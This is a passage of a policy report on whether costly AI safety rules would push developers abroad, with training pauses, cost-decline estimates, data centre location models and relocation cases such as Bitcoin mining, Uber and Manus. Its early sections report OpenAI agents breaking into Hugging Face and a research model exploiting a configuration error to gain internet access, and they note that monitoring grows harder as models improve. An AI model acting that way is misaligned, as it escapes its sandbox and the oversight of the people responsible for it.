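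The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay will have little effect. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that dangerous capabilities arrive a median of only two to three days later in the group's model, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay, so they can start the training run with better methods than they would have had in November.

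OpenAI has paused training twice. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, cites two reasons for concern. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, and early evidence suggested that its forthcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold for longer. Help Net Security adds that higher security standards had caused "significant costs and delays" to OpenAI's research.

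The second pause came in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October, with the models cut off from the internet. OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. The company acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases.

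According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI said that its pause hurt its competitive position and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. But safe development did not require all of this loss, because better security from the start might have prevented both incidents and made the pauses shorter or unnecessary.

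### Converting delay into efficiency

Comparing a delay with Christiano's 10% requires converting the delay into a ratio of costs. The conversion below is this report's own calculation, based on an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of how fast AI gets cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that the cost falls about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

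A developer who is *d* days behind pays 13^(d/365) times as much as an up-to-date rival for the same result. A delay of about two weeks means paying 10% more, and a six-week delay means paying about 34% more.

The answer depends heavily on how fast the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls. Roodman and Bye found that this cost falls 75-fold a year when the level is first reached, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. The table applies all three rates to four delays. The longest delay comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which modelled Amodei's proposal that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. It found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 126 days.

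| Delay | Gap if costs fall 4.7-fold a year | 13-fold | 75-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days (upper end of the AI Futures Project's estimate for Anthropic) | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| 14 days (OpenAI's August pause) | 6% | 10% | 18% |
| 42 days (Anthropic's delay at face value) | 19% | 34% | 64% |
| 126 days (a 60-day wait, as modelled by Gould and Bostock) | 71% | 142% | 344% |

Whether Anthropic's delay is counted as three days or 42 matters more than which rate is used. With 2% friction, keeping a project in place takes a location advantage of about 4% if the gap is 2%, and about 37% if the gap is 34%. The lower figure is probably closer for a delay that leaves research running, and the higher one for a pause that stops most work.

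A waiting period can also delay development by more than its stated length, because the wait recurs with each new model. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. Gould and Bostock expect this to postpone superintelligence by 37 days, and Lifland expects it to delay earlier milestones by two to four weeks if the company keeps to it throughout. Both estimates come from versions of the AI Futures Project's model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

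The same conversion shows why the disagreement between Alexander and Krishnan matters. If safety rules add 1% to costs, the gap stays at 1%. If they instead slow a company's progress by 1%, the company is almost four days behind after a year, which equals a 2.6% gap, and the gap passes 10% in under four years. A 10% slowdown would produce a 10% gap in about four and a half months. Companies that fall behind can copy those ahead, so the gap would probably not keep growing at this rate. Even so, a rule that slows research is a bigger problem for Christiano's argument than one that costs the same amount of money up front.

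### Limits of the conversion

The conversion assumes that a delay holds back everything a developer does. But a company that pauses its own training loses only the progress it would have made itself. It can still buy better chips and learn from other companies' published research, and these account for part of the fall in costs.

The Epoch figures also track what users pay, which can differ from what AI costs to produce. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competition brings the price down. One reader of their article objected that investors are subsidising users, which would also make prices a poor guide to costs. Another argued that the price of finished work falls more slowly than the price of reaching a given benchmark score, because finished work includes retries and a person's final check. If that is right, each week of delay gives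 up less efficiency than the table shows.

Prices also fell at different rates for different kinds of task, by 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. At these rates, a six-week delay would be worth about 25% to 40%.

A deeper problem with treating lateness as extra cost is that a delayed developer can match yesterday's best model at a higher price, but can't match today's at any price until it has caught up. The price of an existing capability falls, but Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* notes that the cost of training the most advanced models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. A 34% gap therefore understates how much a six-week delay can hurt a developer whose customers need the best available model, though it may overstate the harm if they are content with an older one.

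A developer may also catch up after a single delay, which closes the gap, whereas a safeguard that uses 20% more computing does so for as long as the model runs. Delays that recur with every model have a more lasting effect. Two six-week delays that both put a company further behind would together equal a gap of about 80%.

### Systems much more capable than people

These figures all concern models that exist or that companies expect to build soon. No one has measured how much efficiency developers would give up to make systems safe once they are much more capable than people, and the loss could be far larger.

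Amodei writes that developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, and he opposes stopping AI development. Experience with current models partly supports him. Anthropic made its classifiers cheaper and more effective, and OpenAI expects AI to do most security work soon, which could keep the cost of protection down. If AI also speeds up safety research, safe methods might arrive soon after the capabilities that need them.

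Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, disagrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. But he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence, and thinks Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful work will be enough. Success with current models is weak evidence that safeguards will work on superintelligence, because a safeguard that works on a model people understand can fail on one they don't. InfoCom reports that OpenAI found monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable.

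Lifland expects safe development to lose efficiency mainly through delay. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and he doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI. Even Amodei has argued that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. At Epoch's rate, a one-year delay equals a 13-fold gap and a two-year delay equals a 169-fold gap. The conversion is least reliable over such long periods, but even the one-year gap would be larger than the tenfold gap that Christiano thought society was unlikely to handle.

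Researchers could spend two years finding a safety method that adds only 5% to the cost of running a system. Christiano's argument would apply well after that discovery, but it would help much less during the two years before it, when developers elsewhere could use unsafe systems that had no safe equivalent.

Some proposals would make the gap permanent for certain tasks. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to raise those limits as safety techniques improve. They argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. If they are right, a safe system would have to leave some tasks undone for as long as the limit stood. A developer who ignored the limit could do those tasks, and no location advantage would make up for a compliant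 developer's inability to do them.

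## How much better are the leading places for AI development?

With a 10% efficiency gap and 2% friction, a leading jurisdiction needs a location advantage of at least 12.2% to keep projects from moving elsewhere. No one has measured that advantage for AI development as a whole. For data centres, the best place seems to be only about 2% better than the next best. Access to skilled staff, investors and suppliers would have to provide the rest, and the evidence on how much it adds is indirect.

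### A model of data centres in ten countries

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, models the same hypothetical data centre in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States. The data centre draws 100 megawatts, about a tenth as much as the largest cluster operating in March 2026. The paper estimates the data centre's life cycle value in each country, which is what all its future cash flows are worth today. This includes twelve years of costs, taxes and revenue, plus an estimate of what the business would be worth afterwards. The estimate for the United States is about $10 billion.

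The UAE ranks first, with a value 3.5% above that of the United States. Finland and Canada come next, India is fifth and Germany is last. The ranking closely follows how long each country takes to get from project approval to running chips, which is about 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany.

Speed matters because a delay postpones income, and a site of this size earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. A one-year delay takes about 5.5% off the value of the American site, which is a bigger loss than if the price of electricity doubled. It would also drop the United States from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. India's site is therefore worth at most about 5.5% less than the American one with no delay.

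Differences between countries are small because most of the money goes on equipment that costs about the same everywhere. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a Bank of America estimate that chips and other computing equipment make up about 80% of the capital cost of an AI data centre. Halving the price of the building, wiring and cooling would therefore cut the capital cost by only 10%. India has much cheaper labour and construction than the United States but ranks below it because projects there take longer.

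A leading jurisdiction can lose its advantage for reasons unrelated to AI policy. The UAE's first place, for example, does not account for the recent war between the United States and Iran, in which drones struck data centres in the Gulf. The researchers modelled a short war in which projects start six months late, construction other than computing equipment costs 10% more, and war insurance costs 0.5% of capital spending a year. The UAE then falls 1.7% behind the United States. In a prolonged war, all three figures double, and the UAE falls 7.8% behind and ranks sixth.

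### From value to location advantage

Life cycle value is not quite the right measure for the condition for staying, which concerns output per unit of cost. Value depends on profit, and profit changes by a larger percentage than revenue does. In the Carnegie model, 5% more revenue raises value by about 8.5%, or 1.7 times as much. Dividing each difference in value by 1.7 gives a rough equivalent in output:

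| Site | Value compared with the US site | Rough equivalent in output |
|---|---|---|
| UAE, before the war | +3.5% | +2.1% |
| UAE, short war | −1.7% | −1.0% |
| UAE, prolonged war | −7.8% | −4.6% |
| US, six months late | −3.5% | −2.1% |
| US, one year late | −5.5% | −3.2% |
| US, electricity at twice the price | −4.4% | −2.6% |
| US, without state tax incentives | −3.4% | −2.0% |

On these figures, the UAE has a location advantage of 2.1% over the United States, far below the 12.2% needed to withstand a 10% gap. With 2% friction, a UAE rule could withstand a gap of at most about 0.1%. A rule in the United States alone could not withstand any gap, because the best alternative location is slightly better than the United States.

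Adding more countries has a limited effect. In the prolonged war scenario, the UAE ranks sixth, 7.8% behind the United States, so at least one country outside the usual top five ranks above it. Even if the UAE, the United States, Finland, Canada and India all adopted a rule, a developer leaving the UAE in peacetime could find a site elsewhere that was at most about 7% less productive. With 2% friction, those five countries could withstand a gap of at most about 4.9%.

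The table also shows that if a government made companies wait six months before switching on a new data centre, the loss would be as large as the UAE's whole advantage. A safety rule that applied to models but not to construction would avoid this delay.

### How far to trust the data centre figures

The researchers call their conclusions tentative and put more weight on the trends than on any single number. They based the build times on a limited set of projects and their own judgement. For grid-connected sites in India, they relied mainly on two projects by one company. They assumed a favourable region within each country, such as Texas rather than Massachusetts. The ranking leaves out India's planned tax holiday for foreign-owned data centres, which could lift India above the United States.

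Revenue is a bigger uncertainty, because the model treats it as equal everywhere. When the researchers checked what Amazon and Google charge for older AI chips, prices in most of the ten countries were within a 10% band, but South Korea's were 23% higher. Differences of that size could easily outweigh the UAE's 2.1%. But a developer training its own model doesn't need local customers for its chips, so these prices matter more to cloud companies than to the projects that worried Christiano.

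The model may also understate what speed is worth to a leading developer. In the model, a chip is worth what its owner could charge to rent it out. A company racing to train the next AI model might gain much more than that from having the chip a few months earlier, unless it could rent enough computing power elsewhere in the meantime.

The ten countries do not include China or Malaysia. According to iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026), cheap electricity and good connections to undersea cables have attracted a wave of data centres to Malaysia. Including more countries could only give developers more places to move to, so the leaders' advantage over the best alternative may be even smaller than the model implies.

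### Where the chips are

Computing power is distributed far more unevenly than these costs. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production data that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States. About 10% is in China, including Chinese-made chips, and the remaining 18% is elsewhere. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European Union's share at less than 5% in 2025.

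Ownership is similarly concentrated. The American companies Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some of their data centres are abroad, so this share is not directly comparable with the 72%.

China's share is the least certain. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s, about a third of the country's total, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An older Epoch dataset, which counted large clusters, put China's share at 15% in May 2025, but the Federal Reserve (2026) treats that dataset's figures for China as lower bounds. None of these corrections would bring China's share close to that of the United States.

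Even a small advantage as a place to put AI chips could give the United States its 72% share. If every company chose the best available site, a country that was 2% better than the rest could attract nearly all of them. Shares also reflect history and politics. The largest cloud companies developed in the United States, and US export controls keep many chips out of China regardless of what it would cost to run them there. The UAE ranks first in the Carnegie model, but its share must be below 18%, the total for all countries outside the largest two.

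Concentration can reduce a leading place's advantage for the next project. As data centres fill a popular place, its electricity grid becomes congested and new sites take longer to connect. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that some developers are turning from Germany to Belgium because of the backlog, and that Frankfurt's many existing data centres have used up capacity that AI projects need. A developer choosing where to build must consider the cost of an additional site, which may be much higher than the average cost of existing ones.

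### People and capital

The investment figures are just as lopsided. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a summary of public reporting, puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though Chinese government funds make the comparison unreliable. It also reports projected 2026 capital spending of about $764 billion by the five largest American cloud companies and $102 billion by their main Chinese counterparts.

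Like the shares of compute, these sums show where investors expect good returns, but not how much worse returns would be elsewhere. Capital also crosses borders easily. iG reports that Amazon and Oracle have each invested $6 billion in data centres along the Strait of Malacca, and that Google's parent company announced another $15 billion in November. An American investor willing to fund a data centre in Malaysia might also fund a laboratory in Abu Dhabi. A large pool of investors gives a place an advantage only to the extent that they insist on investing close to home.

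People are probably harder to move. An engineer in a large cluster can change jobs without moving house, and a company there can hire specialists quickly and learn from its neighbours. Leading AI companies keep their researchers in the San Francisco area even though salaries and rents there are among the highest in the world, which suggests that they think these benefits are worth more than the extra cost. This doesn't show how much more, and some companies may stay out of habit or because their founders like living there.

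A rough calculation shows how valuable the cluster would have to be. Suppose a developer in the United States spends 70% of its budget on computing and 30% on staff and everything else, and could move the whole project to the UAE, where computing would be about 2% cheaper. To offset that saving and a 10% gap with 2% friction, staff and everything else would have to cost about 45% more in the UAE for the same result.

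The required improvement is smaller if good researchers also make the computing more productive. A team that learns to train the same model with fewer chips saves on the largest item in the budget. If locating in the cluster of AI companies raises the output of the whole project, an improvement of about 15% is enough. Neither figure is implausible for a young company trying to hire dozens of rare specialists in a city with few of them. A company that could move its whole team would lose much less by leaving.

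### The lag between countries' models

Model quality is another, less direct measure. Most of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when Moonshot released the weights a month earlier.

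Other estimates are somewhat longer. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for open-weight models in the first part of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's estimate of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. The choice of test makes a large difference. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for questions they have seen. American companies may also have stronger models that they haven't released, which would make the true lag longer.

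Roodman and Bye found that costs fall 13-fold each year. At that rate, a developer who is 93 days behind pays almost twice as much for the same result, and one who is four months behind pays about 2.4 times as much. If these cost differences were due to location, they would far exceed the 12.2% advantage that the condition requires.

But the lag is between companies, and a company that moved would take its knowledge, its methods and many of its staff with it. Which company builds a model evidently matters a great deal, whatever the country. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on the same date, almost twice as far as Kimi, even though Amazon had the advantages of being in the United States and Kimi's developer is in Beijing.

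Part of the Chinese lag does come from location. Heffernan cites an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which found that the roughly 16-fold American advantage in training compute should produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimated the actual lead at 6.5 months, because Chinese developers recover about half of the difference by training on the outputs of American models. A developer might therefore lose a lot of computing power by moving to China, which would deter the move. But the condition for staying depends on the best alternative, and a developer escaping an American rule could go to the UAE or Finland instead.

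A jurisdiction can lead in capability without leading in cost. Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports average costs per task in July 2026 of $0.04 for DeepSeek's most capable model, $0.95 for Kimi K3 and $2.75 for Anthropic's Claude Fable. The comparison favours the cheaper models, since Fable can do some work that they can't, and competition between hosts keeps the price of open-weight models close to their running costs. For tasks that all three can do well, though, the leading American model was the most expensive.

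Open weights also make it easier to start AI development in a new place. A developer anywhere can improve a model that is only a few months behind the best, without first recreating years of work done in San Francisco. The developer would still need a lot of hardware. Tom's Hardware notes that Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla's setup for running it uses at least 64 AI chips.

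### Hosting, building and selling in different places

So far, "moving" has meant moving a whole project to another jurisdiction, but developers often divide their work between several. A company can keep its staff in Beijing, for example, and train its models on chips in Malaysia. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, a large data centre in Texas and another under construction in Abu Dhabi. iG reports an estimate from the Institute for Progress that about 24% of China's computing capacity would come from data centres abroad by the end of 2026, three-quarters of them in Southeast Asia, and 31% a year later.

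Developers can move more easily if they rent their chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most leading developers don't own the chips they use. A cloud company that has spent billions of dollars on a building can't take it abroad, which gives the host government considerable power over the company. A developer renting from that company can switch to a provider in another country when its contract expires, so the cost of moving, *m*, may be small for the developer even when it is very large for the cloud company.

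China is a leader in supplying widely used AI models, but most of the paying business goes to American companies. According to Tom's Hardware, seven of the ten models that developers used most in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were open-weight models built in China. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

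How much a government can rely on its location advantage therefore depends on what its rule covers. If a US rule covered only models trained in American data centres, a developer could keep its researchers in San Francisco and rent chips in Abu Dhabi. It would keep all the benefits of the cluster and, judging by the data centre figures, lose nothing on computing. If the rule covered any model that a company's American staff developed, wherever the chips were, the company would have to move or replace those staff to escape it. The second kind of rule gives a government a much better chance of withstanding a 10% gap, but the government would have to find out what its companies were doing in data centres that its inspectors can't enter.

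## Do projects leave when one place tightens its rules?

Some projects leave within days, while others mostly stay despite years of warnings that they will go. In three cases outside AI, whether projects left depended largely on how much they would have had to leave behind. AI companies seem to follow the same pattern. A start-up with about a hundred staff moved from China to Singapore within months, while OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their headquarters in San Francisco. The US and Chinese governments can also use the law to obstruct some departures.

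### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that compete to add the next batch of transactions to the currency's public record, and the winner receives new coins. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, uses miners' internet addresses to estimate their locations. It estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell from about three-quarters in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021. On 21 May 2021, a committee of China's cabinet called for a crackdown on mining. Provincial governments closed mines over the following weeks, and national authorities confirmed the ban in September.

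The world's total mining power fell by about half between May and early July, but by December it was back to its old level. The centre's estimates show where the capacity went:

| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |

The zero for August is probably wrong. China's share jumped to 22% in September, and the centre suspects that many miners never stopped but used foreign internet addresses until they felt safe. The fall from 46% to 21% means mining in China only roughly halved, even though the government had banned it outright and could cut off the electricity. Reuters reported an industry estimate that China still had 14% of the world's mining in October 2025.

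Bitcoin's design rewarded the miners who escaped the ban. The network issues new coins at about the same rate however many machines compete for them, so when half the machines stop, each remaining machine soon earns about twice as many coins. AI developers don't compete for a fixed reward like this, though a developer that escapes a rule may win customers from those that obey it.

China's ban on cryptocurrency mining is weak evidence of how developers would respond to a modest safety rule, because it gave miners no legal way to continue in China. But it shows how quickly a computing industry can replace half its capacity when its machines are portable and other places have spare electricity. Kazakhstan, where some miners moved, soon ran short of power, and its grid operator cut them off in January 2022.

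### Uber's self-driving cars

On 14 December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without the permit that California required for testing them. The permit cost $150, and companies that held one had to report crashes and how often a person took over from the software. Uber argued that its cars didn't count as autonomous because an employee was always watching the road. A week later, the state revoked the registrations of all 16 cars. The next day, Uber put them on a truck to Arizona, which required no such permit and whose governor, Doug Ducey, publicly welcomed them.

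Complying would have cost Uber very little, and about 20 other companies already had California permits. But moving was also inexpensive, because Uber only had to relocate the cars. In March 2017, Uber got a permit too and returned some cars to California's roads. A project can therefore leave because of a rule that costs almost nothing to follow, but it may also come back.

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Governor Doug Ducey suspended Uber's tests in the state eight days later. In May, Uber closed its Arizona programme and laid off about 300 people. Other companies, including Google's sister company Waymo, continued testing in the state.

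The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious US accidents, found that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It mainly blamed the safety driver, who was looking at a phone. It also listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and Arizona's insufficient oversight as contributing factors. California's rules might not have prevented the crash, because Uber had a permit by then and could have run the same software there. Still, Arizona had attracted the tests partly by requiring less of companies, and it acted against Uber only after Herzberg's death.

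### Carbon pricing in Europe

Since 2005, the EU's emissions trading scheme has made power stations and many factories hand over an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Opponents warned that makers of steel, cement and chemicals would move production abroad. Economists call such a shift carbon leakage and measure it as the rise in emissions elsewhere divided by the fall at home.

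Branger and Quirion (2014) reviewed 25 modelling studies and found that most predicted leakage of between 5% and 25%, with an average of 14%, if governments did nothing about imports. At that average, for every 100 tonnes of emissions cut at home, about 14 would reappear abroad. Part of this leakage involves no relocation, because when one region burns less fuel, the world price falls and other regions burn more.

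Empirical studies have found less leakage than the models predicted. Naegele and Zaklan (2019) examined trade in manufactured goods and found no evidence that the EU's emissions trading scheme had caused any. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2022) followed 1,122 multinational companies from 2007 to 2014 and found no sign that those covered by the scheme had shifted emissions to their sites outside Europe. Koch and Basse Mama (2019) reached a similar conclusion for most German multinationals, but found that a small group of more mobile firms, outside the most energy-intensive industries, invested more abroad.

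These results mostly reflect a mild rule. Allowances often cost less than €10 a tonne in those years, and the EU gave exposed industries many of them for free. A company with free allowances still gains by polluting less, because it can sell the ones it doesn't need. Prices have since risen several-fold, so the early studies can't show how industry would respond to a stricter version of the scheme.

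Borrowing the idea behind free allowances, a government could pay part of the cost of testing or monitoring AI without lowering the standard developers have to meet. Developers would then have less reason to leave, and the public would pay some of the cost of safety.

### What makes a project easy to move

The three industries differed in their equipment, their dependence on local people and suppliers, and where they could sell:

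| Activity | Equipment | Local ties | Where it sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining | Machines that fit in a shipping container | Cheap electricity and a few technicians | Anywhere |
| Uber's tests | 16 cars | Safety drivers and roads | Nowhere yet |
| Steel and cement | Plants that last for decades | Suppliers, skilled workers and transport links | Often nearby, because the goods are heavy |

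AI development has features of all three. Companies can deliver a model over the internet from almost anywhere, and AI chips are as portable as mining machines. But a Bitcoin mine needs little more than a shed, fans and a power connection, while even the fastest country in the Carnegie model takes about 22 months to get an AI data centre running. The miners recovered in half a year. A developer might do the same if it could rent foreign chips immediately, but not if it had to wait for a new building.

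The other constraint on moving is staff, because a leading AI company depends on hundreds of researchers who may not want to relocate. Uber avoided this problem by moving only the activity that California regulated, and an AI developer could likewise move its training runs or tests without moving its staff.

### Manus moves to Singapore

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research or coding with little supervision. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in Beijing in 2022. It launched Manus in March 2025 and soon afterwards raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, an American venture capital firm.

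The US restricts American investment in Chinese AI companies, and officials began investigating Benchmark, which had invested in one called Butterfly Effect. *Caught between great powers* (News, 2026) cites a source who told AFP that Butterfly Effect had planned to send only a small team to Singapore, but moved all its operations there because of the investigation. In the summer of 2025, the company laid off dozens of staff in Beijing and Wuhan and moved its core employees. So the company left China mainly because of an American rule.

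The company also had commercial reasons to go. Its chief executive, Xiao Hong, said that foreign users might be willing to pay five times as much for software as Chinese users (The Wire China, 2026). It had registered a company in Singapore in 2023, well before the investigation. It also had little to move. By December 2025 it had 105 employees across Singapore, Tokyo and Silicon Valley, and it relied mainly on Anthropic's Claude rather than training its own models.

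Meta announced in late December that it was buying Manus, reportedly for about $2 billion. It promised that Manus would have no continuing Chinese ownership, according to Crellin (2026), *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*. China's commerce ministry opened a review in January. In March, the country's main economic planning agency summoned Xiao and Manus's chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and then told them they couldn't leave the country, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China*.

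On 27 April 2026, the agency ordered Meta and Manus to undo the deal. *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a client alert from the law firm O'Melveny, says this was the first time China had used its 2021 rules on foreign investment to reverse a completed purchase. The order gave no reasons and referred to the Manus "project" instead of a specific legal entity. O'Melveny concludes that moving a company's headquarters doesn't put Chinese technology or staff beyond the authorities' reach.

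Meta and Manus separated their operations in May. The founders and earlier investors then bought the shares back at Meta's price, and the Chinese technology company Tencent took over Benchmark's stake, according to The Business Times' *Manus eyes US$4 billion value in first round since Meta breakup*. Manus announced in August that it would soon be independent again. Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* (2026) dates the formal change to 1 September.

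### What China could undo

China reversed Meta's purchase of Manus but not the company's move to Singapore, where it still has its international headquarters. Manus raised more than $500 million in October at a valuation of $4 billion, twice what Meta had paid, and Chinese investors now own most of it. Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026) reports that the authorities have lifted both exit bans. The company is hiring in Beijing again. A later commentary, Lianhe Zaobao's *财经人语：卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026), reports that it had more than a hundred employees in Singapore in December.

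Investors didn't suffer much. Benchmark made several times its money, and Manus is worth more than before. But the founders couldn't travel freely for months, which may worry other Chinese entrepreneurs more than the cancelled deal does. Wendy Chang of the Mercator Institute for China Studies told AFP that Beijing had "tolerated" such moves for a while, and that the crackdown was a signal to its own technology leaders (AWP Alliance News, *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*, 2026).

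The authorities could use exit bans only because Xiao and Ji went to Beijing when summoned. Both were still Chinese citizens, and Xiao was the legal representative of a company registered in the city. China would find it harder to pressure founders who had cut these ties and stayed away.

Manus shows that a small AI company can move within months, and that its home government can still control who buys it. A safety regulator would need to control what the company builds, which is harder to do from another country. Manus also wasn't escaping a safety rule, and it had much less to move than a company that trains leading models would.

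### China's draft export controls

China could not use its technology export rules to reverse the purchase of Manus, and in October 2026 it proposed stronger ones. The draft would add 40 technologies to the country's export control list, 23 of them related to AI. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), it would ban exports of 14 of the technologies and require a licence for the other 26. The commerce ministry took comments until 15 November, but companies had to start registering exports of all 40 immediately, including exports already under way.

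The draft covers the core technology of large models, including their weights, source code and training methods. A model falls under it by meeting any one of three tests:

- Training used at least 10^26 computing operations.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.
- The model ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, safety or use.

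In October, ChinaTalk counted no released Chinese models that met the first test and four that met the second. The third could cover many more, because the draft doesn't specify whose rankings to use.

A company has to register if it sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it to a foreigner or passes control of it to a foreign owner. ChinaTalk thinks the rule on foreign control would cover a deal like Meta's purchase of Manus, even if the company moved its headquarters first. Deploying a covered model overseas would also count as an export, though a Chinese company using its own foreign data centres might get a licence automatically, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

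Such controls raise the cost of moving, *m*, because a company that leaves may have to abandon its technology. But they don't cover technology that is already public. Moonshot AI has published the weights of its Kimi models, so a team that left the company could download them abroad. The team would still lose unpublished models, training data and code.

The commerce ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. But the draft restricts where technology can go and doesn't make developers in China build it more safely. The draft would support Christiano's argument only if China also had strict safety rules for the companies it prevented from leaving.

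### Could a leading company leave the United States?

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, published by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that a US president could easily stop a leading developer from moving abroad, and probably would. To escape American control completely, a company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property. Redwood Research thinks the government could stop all of these from leaving except the staff.

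Export regulations cover the chips even if a company is shipping its own equipment abroad and nobody is buying it, and the president can change which items need a licence. To stop money from moving, a president can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows blocking transactions with foreign parties after declaring an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Redwood Research thinks this act would also let the government block transfers of model weights. The president can use both laws without a new vote in Congress, and people who violate either one can go to prison.

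A leading AI company would find it almost impossible to leave in secret. Smugglers typically move a few thousand chips at a time, while the company would need to move millions. Hundreds of employees would have to know the plan, and banks and cloud companies would face penalties for helping. If the company abandoned its chips and started again, the government could press manufacturers not to sell it new ones. The company would also lose access to American investors and almost every major international bank.

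The legal case is strong but has gaps. In 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers act didn't authorise President Trump's tariffs, though Redwood Research replies that tariffs are taxes and a ban on transactions is not. The act also exempts "informational materials", and courts used that exemption in 2020 to block restrictions on TikTok. A company could argue that model weights qualify too. Export controls would give the government a stronger legal basis.

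### Export controls on Anthropic's models

The government soon showed that it could use export controls in this way. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that, to comply, the company had to switch off both models for every customer.

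Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the order's breadth unprecedented and says it probably rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence. The government lifted the order on 30 June. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on future releases.

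The episode supports Redwood Research's view that the executive branch can act quickly. But no export restriction had covered these models before the order, so the government has to act before a company sends its weights abroad. A company can copy these files in hours, and one that serves customers from foreign data centres may already keep copies there. Officials would probably have plenty of warning if a whole company were leaving, but much less if it were only transferring files.

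### Would the government use its powers?

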